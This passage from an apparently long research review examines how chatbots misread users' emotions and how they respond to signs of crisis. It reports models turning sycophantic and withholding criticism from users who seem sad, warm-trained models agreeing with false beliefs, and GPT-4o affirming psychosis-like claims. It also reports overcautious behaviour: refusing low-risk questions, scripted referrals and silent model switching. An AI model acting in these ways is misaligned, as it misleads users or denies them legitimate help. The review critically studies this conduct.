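2. Users believe a confident reading more readily than a hedged one.
3. A false reading does harm when the user believes it or feels dismissed by it.
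4. Vulnerable users are more likely than others to come to harm.

There is decent evidence that people let a machine's reading change how they describe their own feelings, and that dismissive replies upset people at the time. There is much less evidence that confident wording causes these effects, or that a chatbot's misreading has lasting ones. Most of what researchers know comes from studies of related subjects such as body sensors, made-up predictions and psychotherapy.

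### Whether users notice a reading

People can notice when a machine misreads their emotions, and a misreading they reject may annoy them without misleading them. *Speejis* (2025) describes a tool that adds emojis to voice messages based on the emotion it detects in the speaker's voice. One user noticed that it kept reading them as sad and said "that is not my feeling", explaining that this was just how they spoke. The people who complained that ChatGPT told them to "take a breath" also noticed the assumption behind the phrase and rejected it.

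Other people defer to the system's reading of their emotions. Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many expected it to measure their emotions objectively. The researchers then ran a study with 64 people using skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so roughly indicates arousal. They presented this kind of data as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation.

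The labels shifted people's judgements of their own emotions. Participants described ways they had tested the system, but they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

Stress and engagement can both raise skin conductance, so either label was consistent with the data. The result fits Barrett's view that people need a concept to turn a bodily state into a particular emotion, and it suggests that someone else can supply the concept. It doesn't show whether the participants felt more stressed or only began calling the same feeling stress.

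People may trust a display of their emotions even when its designers try to discourage them. *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection* (Howell, Devendorf and colleagues, 2018) describes Ripple, a shirt with three pinstripes that change colour when the wearer's skin conductance rises suddenly. Its designers wanted wearers to question it, so they kept the display small, named no emotions and used a crude algorithm that exercise or warm weather could set off. The 17 people who wore it over two days still rarely questioned whether it reflected their feelings. Some liked the connection it gave them between body and emotion, while others became insecure about how much they felt.

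Neither of these devices was a chatbot. Users have less reason to defer to a chatbot, which usually has only what they have typed, than to a sensor that appears to measure something they can't observe. But a chatbot can give reasons for its reading and mention things the user said weeks ago and has forgotten. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment by Hollis and colleagues with a language model, for example by giving people different written interpretations of the same message and then asking what they felt.

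Users are unlikely to notice a model's reading of their emotional state if the model acts on it without stating it. If a model infers that a user is fragile and leaves out a criticism, the user sees a kind reply and cannot tell what is missing.

### Whether confidence makes a reading more believable

The idea that users believe confident readings more than hedged ones comes mainly from research on factual answers, such as the geography experiment by Rathi and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tested whether more people believe a wrong account of their feelings when it is worded confidently than when the same account is hedged.

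Wearers trusted Ripple even though it used no words, which gives some reason to doubt that wording matters most. What people think a system is may matter more. Scientific American describes an experiment in which everyone talked to the same chatbot, but researchers gave people different expectations of it. Those who expected it to be caring reported better conversations than those who expected bad intentions.

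Showing sensitivity to emotion may also make a chatbot seem more competent than it is. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 30 people brought an invented computer problem to one of two versions of a GPT-3.5 chatbot. One adapted its tone to the emotion in their messages and the other stayed neutral. Participants' average agreement that the chatbot was trustworthy was 4.1 out of 5 for the adaptive version and 3.1 for the neutral one, although there was no clear difference in how many problems were solved. This is weak evidence, because the study was a class project whose participants were friends and relatives of the researchers. If the pattern holds, users will put more trust in a chatbot's technical advice when it opens with "That sounds really frustrating".

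General warnings may do little to reduce a chatbot's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to treat whatever users had done as reasonable and morally acceptable while discussing a personal issue with them. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A hedge on a particular reading might work better because it shows the user which claim to check, but this remains to be tested.

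#### The Barnum effect

Some readings are easy to believe because they would fit almost anyone. People tend to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls this the Barnum effect, or the personal validation effect. In the classic demonstration, published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality profile but told them that each profile was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5.

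A chatbot can easily make statements about feelings that apply to many people. "You've been carrying more than people realise", for example, would seem true to most people who have had a hard month and to many who haven't. Such a sentence is rarely false, so it usually isn't a misreading, but a user who accepts it may credit the model with insight and then be less critical of a specific claim, such as "and you resent your sister for it".

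Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition*, tested whether people believe made-up AI predictions about themselves. After a simulated investment game, 238 participants read invented predictions about their own investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or a personality test. People who received favourable predictions rated the AI predictions about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, roughly the same as the personality test predictions and 0.7 points higher than the astrology ones. They rated the predictions slightly higher for being personal than for being valid.

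People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. The study found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were less likely to be taken in. The difference between the least and most favourable attitudes to AI on the scale corresponded to about 1.4 points of perceived validity.

Participants who received unfavourable predictions rated the predictions' validity 1.2 points lower. This is mildly reassuring, because most sympathetic readings describe something unpleasant. But many also contain a compliment. "You've been holding everything together for everyone else" attributes strain to the user and praises them for bearing it. People probably know more about how they feel than about themselves as investors.

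### The harm of feeling dismissed

A wrong reading can hurt even if the user never believes it, because it may show that nobody has listened. Psychologists have studied a distinct but overlapping fault called invalidation, which means treating someone's feeling as wrong, absent or unreasonable. If a nurse writes that they are furious about the new rota, the reply "You're jealous of whoever got the good shifts" misreads them. "It's only a rota, there's no point being furious" reads them correctly but invalidates them. "You seem a bit tired" arguably does both, since it replaces the anger with something milder.

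The best-known experiment on invalidation is Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011), *The Impact of Validating and Invalidating Responses on Emotional Reactivity*. Participants were randomly assigned to receive validating or invalidating responses while they did several minutes of stressful arithmetic. Those who received invalidating responses had more negative feelings, faster heart rates and higher skin conductance during the task.

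The experiment shows that the response someone gets can affect their distress within minutes, in both physical measures and self-reports. However, it compared validating and invalidating responses with each other, so the difference may come as much from validation calming people as from invalidation upsetting them. The responses also came from a person, whose disapproval probably matters more to most people than a chatbot's. And because the invalidation was deliberate, the study can't show how people react to an honest mistake.

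Well-meant replies can also be invalidating. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2026) studied positive replies that don't fit the distress they respond to. These replies can be dismissive (implying that the person is overreacting), minimising (playing the problem down with generic advice) or unrealistic (promising that everything will work out). They collected 745 Reddit posts with their highest-ranked human replies, and had a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, reply to the same posts. Trained annotators then labelled both sets of replies.

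The annotators judged 15.4% of the model's replies to posts from grief and stress forums dismissive, compared with 7.0% of human replies, and 33.0% minimising, compared with 26.8%. On posts asking for everyday or relationship advice, people minimised the problem more often than the model did, in 56.8% of replies compared with 19.4%. The model's replies were therefore worse than people's only where the distress was likely to be greater.

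These figures have major limitations. The model has one billion parameters, making it far smaller than the chatbots most people use. Agreement between annotators was only fair on the grief and stress posts, with a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.88 on the milder ones. The labels also come from third parties rather than the people who wrote the posts, and a bereaved person might find "Everyone goes through this" either insulting or comforting.

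### The harm of believing the wrong word

If a user accepts a wrong reading, the consequences depend partly on what naming a feeling does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Naming a feeling can ease distress, as the 2011 experiment with unpleasant pictures found. In *Feelings Into Words* (2012), Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske asked 88 people who feared spiders to approach a live tarantula. Some described their fear, while others tried to think about the spider more neutrally, talked about something unrelated or said nothing. A week later, those who had named their fear showed less physical arousal near a spider than the other groups, though they didn't report being less afraid.

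Naming a feeling can also make it harder to change. In *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies of Emotion Regulation*, Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) report two experiments with 140 people in total. Participants were less successful at seeing an upsetting picture in a less upsetting way if they first named the emotion it gave them. Naming also interfered with accepting the feeling. The researchers suggest that a name may "crystallize" an experience that was still open to change.

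The two findings are compatible. Naming a feeling may help someone face it when they already recognise it, such as fear of a spider, but may hinder them while they are still working out what an event means to them. Someone who has just learned that their sister got the job is closer to the second situation. If a model immediately tells them they are jealous, they may settle on an interpretation they would otherwise have revised by the evening.

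This goes some way beyond what the research tested. Participants chose their own words, which were presumably about right, and no comparable experiment has examined what happens when someone else supplies a wrong one. Hollis and colleagues showed that a supplied label can change people's self-reports, but they did not show that people coped worse afterwards.

Wrong readings probably do most of their harm when users believe them and act on them. A user who accepts that they are jealous of their sister may avoid her for a month when all they needed was help with the rent. A user whose manager is bullying them may accept that they are burnt out, take a week's holiday and come back to the same manager. These examples are plausible but hypothetical, and users would correct most such mistakes once they noticed that what they tried hadn't helped.

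Users may also respond by saying less. Andalibi and Buss (2020), in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, interviewed 13 American social media users about systems that infer emotions from posts. Participants feared that these systems would misrepresent them, manipulate them or damage their mental health. They mainly expected to respond by posting less, writing more vaguely or leaving the platform. If chatbot users reacted similarly, the model would have even less evidence for its next reading. However, the participants were predicting their own behaviour, and people often keep using services they say they distrust.

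### How a reading changes the rest of the reply

A model's inference about a user's feelings can affect parts of its reply unrelated to feelings. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were wrong. Each model first judged the post as somebody else's story, then replied to the same text as a message from a user. Any difference between the two judgements must come from presenting the writer as the user, or from chance.

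In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been nasty to them at college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. When evaluating the story, the model called this highly unethical and a severe breach of duty. When replying to the juror directly, it wrote only that jurors are expected to be impartial. When its instructions added that the user had been feeling sad lately, it wrote that some satisfaction at the outcome was understandable.

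All seven models softened their judgements when they addressed the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not repeat 27.7% of the negative judgements it had made when the same posts were presented as stories about third parties, and Llama 3.3 did not repeat 46.3%. Shifts in the other direction were rare, so chance can't explain the pattern.

Adding a line about the user's recent emotional state made the models withhold more. The average increase across models was 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Since even joy had a sizeable effect, much of the increase seems to come from mentioning any emotion at all. Getting the emotion wrong therefore matters less here than carrying an emotional description into a conversation where it doesn't belong.

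The researchers also tested 400 unpopular opinions. When a model had disagreed with an opinion and was then told that the author was distressed, it usually avoided taking a position rather than agreeing. For GPT-4o, distress raised the rate of such evasions by 57.9 percentage points, though GPT-4o had initially disagreed outright with fewer than 40 of the opinions.

The researchers supplied the emotion, either in the system's instructions or in an earlier message from the user. The models didn't have to infer it, so the study doesn't directly show what a misreading does. But the instructions resemble what a chatbot with a memory might store. Suppose a user complains of loneliness one evening in March and the chatbot saves this as a standing fact. In May the user is content and asks whether it was wrong to skip a friend's wedding. The outdated note could soften the answer, and the user couldn't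 tell from the reply.

It is also unclear how much of the withheld criticism the users deserved. Claude judged the writer to be in the wrong in 94% of the posts and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B in 58%, so at least one of them is poorly calibrated at judging fault. A friend might reasonably wait a day before telling a distressed person that they behaved badly, but a chatbot that softens its answer to a single question may never return to the subject.

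Uncritical replies affect what people intend to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had participants discuss their own real conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They were also more eager to keep using it, so user satisfaction would not reveal the problem.

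#### Warmth and factual errors

Emotional context can also make models less accurate about facts, especially when developers have trained them to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained each of five models on real conversations in which they had made the model's replies friendlier. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, medicine, conspiracy theories and common falsehoods.

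Training models to be warmer raised their error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user expressed sadness along with the question, the gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The warm versions were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief. In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

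Training alone did not cause the problem. Three of the models performed about as well as the originals, or better, when the researchers trained them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. The researchers suspect that models learn to associate warmth with avoiding contradiction because the two often occur together in human writing.

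Better readings wouldn't remove these problems and might worsen some of them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations between 38 people and GPT-4.1 Mini. Having this context tended to make models more agreeable. The models also mirrored users' views of the world more, but only when they could infer those views accurately. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that information about a user made them more emotionally aligned with that user. Its effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. A model can therefore correctly infer that a user is sad and still serve them badly by agreeing with them.

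### Which users are most at risk

Vulnerable users are those whose state, age or condition makes them more likely to believe a misreading or makes it more harmful to them. They face a higher risk by definition, so the question is which people fit the description. The two factors multiply, so someone who is twice as likely as others to believe a misreading, and twice as likely to suffer from it once they do, has four times the risk of harm.

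Studies of chatbots for tracking and reflecting on emotions provide limited evidence here because they mostly recruit people other than the users this section discusses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*, reviewed 45 studies of such tools and found that the participants were disproportionately young, educated and connected to a university. The rest of this section therefore combines inference with tests on models and research on therapy.

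Language model experiments provide more evidence about people with depression than about any other group, although they study sadness and distress rather than the diagnosis. The sycophancy and warmth experiments show that models can give less honest or less accurate answers to users who seem sad. They don't show how those answers affect someone who is depressed.

Older research suggests that depressed people would readily accept some negative misreadings. In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) offered people a choice between a favourable and an unfavourable assessment of their personality. 82% of the depressed participants chose the unfavourable one, compared with only 25% of those with high self-esteem. In the study by Lee and colleagues, people on average found negative AI predictions less convincing, but that may not apply to someone who already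 thinks badly of themselves. Most users might find "You feel like a burden to everyone" absurd, but a depressed user might take it as confirmation.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how chatbots affect people with alexithymia, who struggle to identify their own feelings. They may have less to check a reading against, and could begin to doubt how much they feel, as some Ripple wearers did. They could also benefit more than most from help finding a word. Therapists sometimes give such clients a list of feelings to choose from, which helps with vocabulary but leaves the decision to the client, whereas a chatbot that says "You're angry" makes the decision for them.

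Borderline personality disorder involves intense, rapidly changing emotions and unstable relationships. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy to treat it, proposed that it arises when an emotionally sensitive child grows up among people who persistently invalidate what the child feels. Validation is therefore a central part of her treatment. If she is right, a chatbot that confidently misreads these users' feelings would repeat the invalidation that contributed to their disorder. However, much of the support for her theory comes from patients' memories of childhood, which present distress can affect. There appears to be no experiment on how people with the disorder respond to a chatbot's misreadings.

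There is some direct evidence on psychosis, though it is mostly about what models say rather than how they affect patients. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, cite a test of 38 models in which GPT-4o affirmed claims suggestive of psychosis 68% of the time. Those claims were about the world, not the user's feelings, but an emotional reading can affirm a delusion indirectly. If a user writes that the neighbours are monitoring their flat, the reply "You must be terrified, being watched like that" may be right about the terror, but it presupposes the surveillance. Another risk seems particular to people with psychosis. Some believe that others can hear their thoughts, and they could take it as proof when a machine confidently names a feeling they never mentioned.

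The concern about adolescents rests on research into how emotions develop. In *The Nonlinear Development of Emotion Differentiation*, Nook, Sasse and colleagues (2018) asked 143 people aged 5 to 25 how strongly a series of upsetting pictures made them feel each of several negative emotions. Adolescents distinguished less sharply between these emotions than younger children or adults did. The researchers' explanation is that young children tend to report one emotion at a time, while adolescents have begun to notice several at once but can't yet separate them well. A teenager who has trouble separating emotions may accept whatever word a chatbot offers, or may resent being told what they feel, as teenagers often do with their parents. No study appears to have tested which reaction to a chatbot is more common.

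Belonging to one of these groups doesn't determine how a person will react. Many people with depression know exactly what they feel, and a user with no diagnosis who hasn't slept for two nights may be more suggestible than any of them. All five groups also face the opposite danger, that a cautious model will miss a crisis.

### What users gain from being understood

People often value a chatbot's ability to recognise a feeling they haven't put into words. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point perceived empathy from a chatbot. Participants said a chatbot understood them if it remembered details, explored their situation in depth or picked up on a feeling they hadn't stated. Almost all regarded its empathy as simulated, but many still found it meaningful.

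Interview participants also counted practical advice as a form of empathy, and some said the same of a chatbot challenging their opinions when appropriate. A model that withholds criticism because a user is sad may be withholding something the user would have experienced as care.

A drawback of feeling understood was that participants revealed more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. When users say more, the model has better evidence, so an early reading that happens to be right can make the next one more reliable. But an early reading that only seems right, such as a Barnum statement, prompts the same disclosures even though the model has not understood the user.

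Ratings of written advice are consistent with the interviews. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found that people rated relationship advice from language models above advice written by humans, both for overall quality and for showing understanding and a wish to help. Neither source was consistently rated better at seeming to share the person's feelings. Telling people that a text came from an AI made little difference. As its title indicates, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026) ties the benefit to people having chosen an AI over a human. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet and receives a remark about their stress hasn't made that choice.

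None of this shows that the readings were correct, because people can feel understood by a statement that would fit anyone. The interviews also left out anyone who had never found a chatbot empathic, including people whom chatbots had repeatedly misread.

Still, a bold reading can sometimes help in a way that a cautious one might not. Linehan treats putting a client's unspoken feeling into words as a form of validation, because it shows the client that the feeling makes sense to someone else. This could matter a great deal to a new mother who feels nothing for her baby and is ashamed to say so. If she writes only that everyone keeps congratulating her, the reply "You don't feel what you expected to feel" could spare her from having to say it first. But if she is delighted and just tired of visitors, the same reply could alarm her.

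The model could write instead, "Some people feel very little at first, and it can be hard to admit. Is it anything like that for you?" This lets her mention the feeling without the model attributing it to her. It may make her feel less recognised than a confident reading would, since she still has to answer the question herself. The size of this effect is unknown because the studies of AI empathy compare machines with people, not confident readings with tentative ones.

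## When an uncertain reading should change what the model does

A user writes that they have just lost their job, then asks for a list of tall bridges in New York. They may be thinking of suicide, or they may want to take photographs. The model has to decide how probable each explanation is, what to tell the user about their state of mind, and how to handle the request. Telling the user they are suicidal would be unjustified on this evidence, and so would simply listing bridges. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o answered a very similar message with a plain list.

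A model may act on a possibility that it should not assert. People do this all the time. Someone who hears that there is a 30% chance of rain, for example, may sensibly take an umbrella but shouldn't say that it will rain.

### When to state a feeling and when to ask

Suppose a correct assertion about a user's feelings is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and asking is worth v whatever the answer turns out to be. If the reading has probability p of being right, the expected value of asserting it is

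p·b − (1 − p)·c

Asserting beats asking when this is greater than v. Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) > c + v, so the model should assert only when

p > (c + v) / (b + c)

If a correct assertion has a value b of 1, a wrong one does harm c of 3, and asking has a value v of 0.2, the threshold for asserting is 0.80. If c is 9, perhaps because the user is likely to believe a wrong assertion and act on it, the threshold rises to 0.92. For the sister message, "You're disappointed" had a 45% chance of being right. With c at 3, asserting it has an expected value of −1.2, compared with 0.2 for asking, so the model should ask. If asking is worth as much as a correct assertion, the threshold reaches 1 and the model should always ask.

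Nobody has measured b, c or v, so the exact thresholds mean little. The rule mainly shows that a model shouldn't assert a reading just because it is more likely right than wrong, if a wrong assertion does more harm than a right one does good. The rule also works only if p is calibrated. A model that is 90% confident in readings that are right 40% of the time would exceed the 0.80 threshold and lose an average of 1.4 per assertion.

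A model can also hedge instead of asserting or asking. Suppose a hedged reading gains 0.7 when it is right and loses 0.8 when it is wrong. With the other values as before, asking is best below a probability of about 0.67, hedging from there to 0.88, and asserting above that. Having a good hedge available therefore raises the probability needed to justify a flat assertion.

The rule treats all wrong readings as equally bad, although calling a user "disappointed" is a smaller mistake if they are a bit sad than if they are delighted. It also treats every question as equally useful, but a third "How does that feel?" in a row is tiresome, and a user with alexithymia may be unable to answer the first. If users come to accept whatever the model says they feel, a model that learns from their replies will overestimate p.

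### Acting on a small probability

Similar arithmetic applies to actions, with very different costs. Let g be the gain from acting when the user is in danger and a the cost of acting when they are not. The model should act when p·g > (1 − p)·a, which means

p > a / (a + g)

If an unneeded question about safety does 1 unit of harm and asking someone in danger brings 100 units of benefit, the model should ask once the probability of danger passes about 1%. If alerting a parent also brings 100 units of benefit but does 50 units of harm when there was no danger, the threshold is about 33%. A 3% chance of danger would justify asking the question but not alerting a parent, and it is far too low to justify telling the user "You're in crisis".

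Before helping with the request about bridges, the model could say it is sorry about the job and ask whether the user is having any thoughts of ending their life. This takes the danger seriously without telling the user what they feel.

Clinicians disagree about how explicitly a reply must acknowledge a user's distress. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians judge models' replies to simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed least often, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had identified the crisis. The researchers attribute this to the unsettled question of whether a reply must name the distress or can show through its response that the model has recognised it.

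### Why most alarms are false

A model that acts on weak signs will mostly act on people who are in no danger, because danger is rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in crisis. A detector that catches 95% of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of everyone else (its specificity) would flag 1,425 of the 1,500, along with 49,925 of the other 998,500 users. Fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

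A flagged user is still about 18 times as likely to be in crisis as the average user, which is enough to justify asking a question under the trade-off assumed above. The detector would need far higher specificity for most alarms to be correct. At 99% specificity, one alarm in eight would be correct, and at 99.9%, about six in ten would be.

Avoiding false alarms is harder when a detector checks every message. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of users who send a hundred harmless messages.

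A crisis trigger's published precision can overstate how often its alerts would be correct where high-risk cases are rarer than in the test set. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports a trigger that catches 80.7% of high-risk cases, wrongly fires on 3.05% of normal ones and has a precision of 96.36%. The paper concludes that the trigger is almost certainly responding to real risk whenever it fires. But those figures imply that about half the test cases were high-risk. If only 0.15% were, about 4% of the trigger's alerts would be correct.

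Real conversations show the same trade-off. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model checked each session four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In a batch from September 2025, psychologists reviewed 276 sessions that the model had flagged at least once but Ash's own classifier had not. Only 45 (16%) contained any risk. In a December batch, the researchers counted only sessions that the model had flagged at least three times. Of the 68 that the classifier had not flagged, 35 (51%) contained risk. The stricter threshold left the psychologists with fewer false alarms, but it would have hidden any real cases that the model flagged only once or twice.

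Ash had given out crisis resources anyway in 77 of the 80 risky sessions that the classifier missed. The other three involved self-harm rather than suicide. Psychologists didn't read sessions that nobody had flagged, so the true number of misses is unknown.

### How ChatGPT responds to signs of distress

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The company said that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. It also planned to notify parents with linked accounts when the system detected such distress in their teenager.

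By the end of the month, the scope seemed wider. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a switch between models for "sensitive and emotional topics". The system switched one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. According to a technical review reported by The Decoder, harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch.

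Many users complained when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder, some said the router had reacted to venting about work, emotional remarks with no suicidal intent, and violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. One said the routing discriminated against mentally ill and neurodivergent users who were safe and wanted to vent. These users were unusually engaged, and many had chosen an older model, so their complaints don't show how often the router misfired for everyone else.

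Routing a conversation to another model still acts on a reading of the user's emotional state, even though it doesn't tell the user "You're distressed". Users who don't know about the routing can't correct the reading. A short notice that another model had answered would have let them object.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) covers three areas and draws on work with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote model replies, rated responses and advised on policy. The compliance scores below are from automated tests of how often replies met OpenAI's own standards before and after an update to GPT-5 on 3 October. The last column shows how many fewer undesired replies clinicians found in the updated model than in GPT-4o.

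| Area | Weekly users with possible signs | Compliance before and after | Reduction in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

For suicide, the 0.15% figure covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. It leaves out people who only hint, and it may include some who are in no danger. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot because these conversations are so rare. The company also acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of them.

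The compliance scores overstate the improvement a typical user would notice. OpenAI built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), and an updated model will tend to look better on cases chosen because its predecessor failed them. The results also cover only replies in difficult conversations, so they don't show how often ChatGPT treats an ordinary complaint as a crisis.

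The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they had found half of the replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and their kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they had approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be below 0.3. Either way, a model can't satisfy every clinician, and a high compliance score partly reflects whose judgement OpenAI wrote into its standards.

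In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, which also ended the routing of distressed messages for them, The Decoder reported. OpenAI justified the change by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. It later criticised the same model for making unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. A model can evidently do better on tests of how it replies to people in crisis and still misread other users.

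#### Using earlier conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a different approach, which is to gather more evidence before deciding. A request can look harmless alone but worrying in light of earlier messages, so ChatGPT now takes more account of what a user said earlier in the same conversation. For rare, serious risks, it can also draw on "safety summaries", short factual notes about previous conversations that the company keeps for a limited time.

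Considering context is a better response to the base-rate problem than lowering the threshold, because context can change the probability that the user is at risk. A question about bridges is much more alarming if the user wrote last night that they couldn't see a reason to go on, and much less alarming if they have been planning a photography trip for a month.

OpenAI reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could carry a misreading into later conversations, though only until its time limit. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies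 written with and without the summaries, which is some evidence that the summaries did little harm to everyday chats. But an average preference could miss harm to a few users whom ChatGPT had wrongly treated as at risk.

### Too little intervention and too much

The argument for acting on weak signs is that a missed crisis can end in death, whereas a needless question usually causes only brief irritation. A user may also show these signs only to a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents had thought her anxiety came from job hunting.

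She had told the chatbot outright, so her case is more about responding to a clear disclosure than spotting a faint one. Models often fall short in responding, too. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. The failure was usually partial, as 94.5% of the conversations in a sample of 200 such cases still offered some route to human help.

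Some researchers openly prefer false alarms. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that its crisis detector leaned slightly towards them and calls this "a desirable safety bias", but the paper's figures show the reverse. The detector cleared all ten of the harmless posts it saw, so it raised no false alarms. Only 77% of the posts it cleared were harmless, which means it also cleared three posts from people in crisis. A developer who assumed that this detector erred on the side of caution would underestimate how often it misses people in crisis, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

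The case against acting on weak signs is that unwarranted intervention patronises people and may stop them from confiding. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. A third did so because they feared being judged by other people. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to contact one. A chatbot that answers every dark remark with a helpline number is offering these users a service that many of them have already avoided.

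Abrupt refusals can feel like rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a scripted referral in the middle of an intimate conversation can leave a distressed person more alone, and cites users who described having to fight the AI for empathy. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a child-safety expert warns that a lonely student who finally seeks support and doesn't get it may conclude that they can never reach out to anyone.

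Models may also withdraw from a conversation without refusing to respond. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played clients who revealed one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. As these accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking, the opposite of what clinicians recommend. The study tested only one open model, OLMo-2-32b, so other models may behave differently.

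A low threshold can stop a chatbot from answering ordinary questions. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash, a mental health chatbot, four questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which state has the highest suicide rate. Ash answered directly about 5% of the time, while three versions of GPT-5 always did. Some caution is reasonable, because people who ask a mental health chatbot such questions are more likely to be at risk than people who ask a search engine, but a student who needed the answer for an essay would soon give up on Ash.

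None of these studies measured how many people stop confiding after a false alarm, which is the figure that matters most here. If one in twenty of the 49,925 wrongly flagged users stopped confiding, that would be about 2,500 people, more than the 1,425 in crisis whom the detector found. Most of the 2,500 would never have been in danger. But people who express strong feelings to a chatbot are the most likely to be flagged, and some of them may need to confide in it later.

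Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies which intervention it means. The evidence of harm concerns refusing, giving scripted replies, withdrawing and switching models without telling the user. The danger of missing a crisis is a reason to do something, but not necessarily one of these. A model can act on a weak sign by staying in the conversation, leaving out dangerous details and asking a question. Ash partly separates the decision to show crisis resources from the decision to change the conversation. When its classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, but the chatbot can continue with the subject the user raised, for example if they mentioned a suicide attempt years ago.

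Consent can also make a stronger intervention less harmful when the model has misread the user. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects users at risk with someone they trust. Users who agreed to this in advance have less reason to feel betrayed by a false alarm. But the feature can only help those who have set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

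### Asking about suicide

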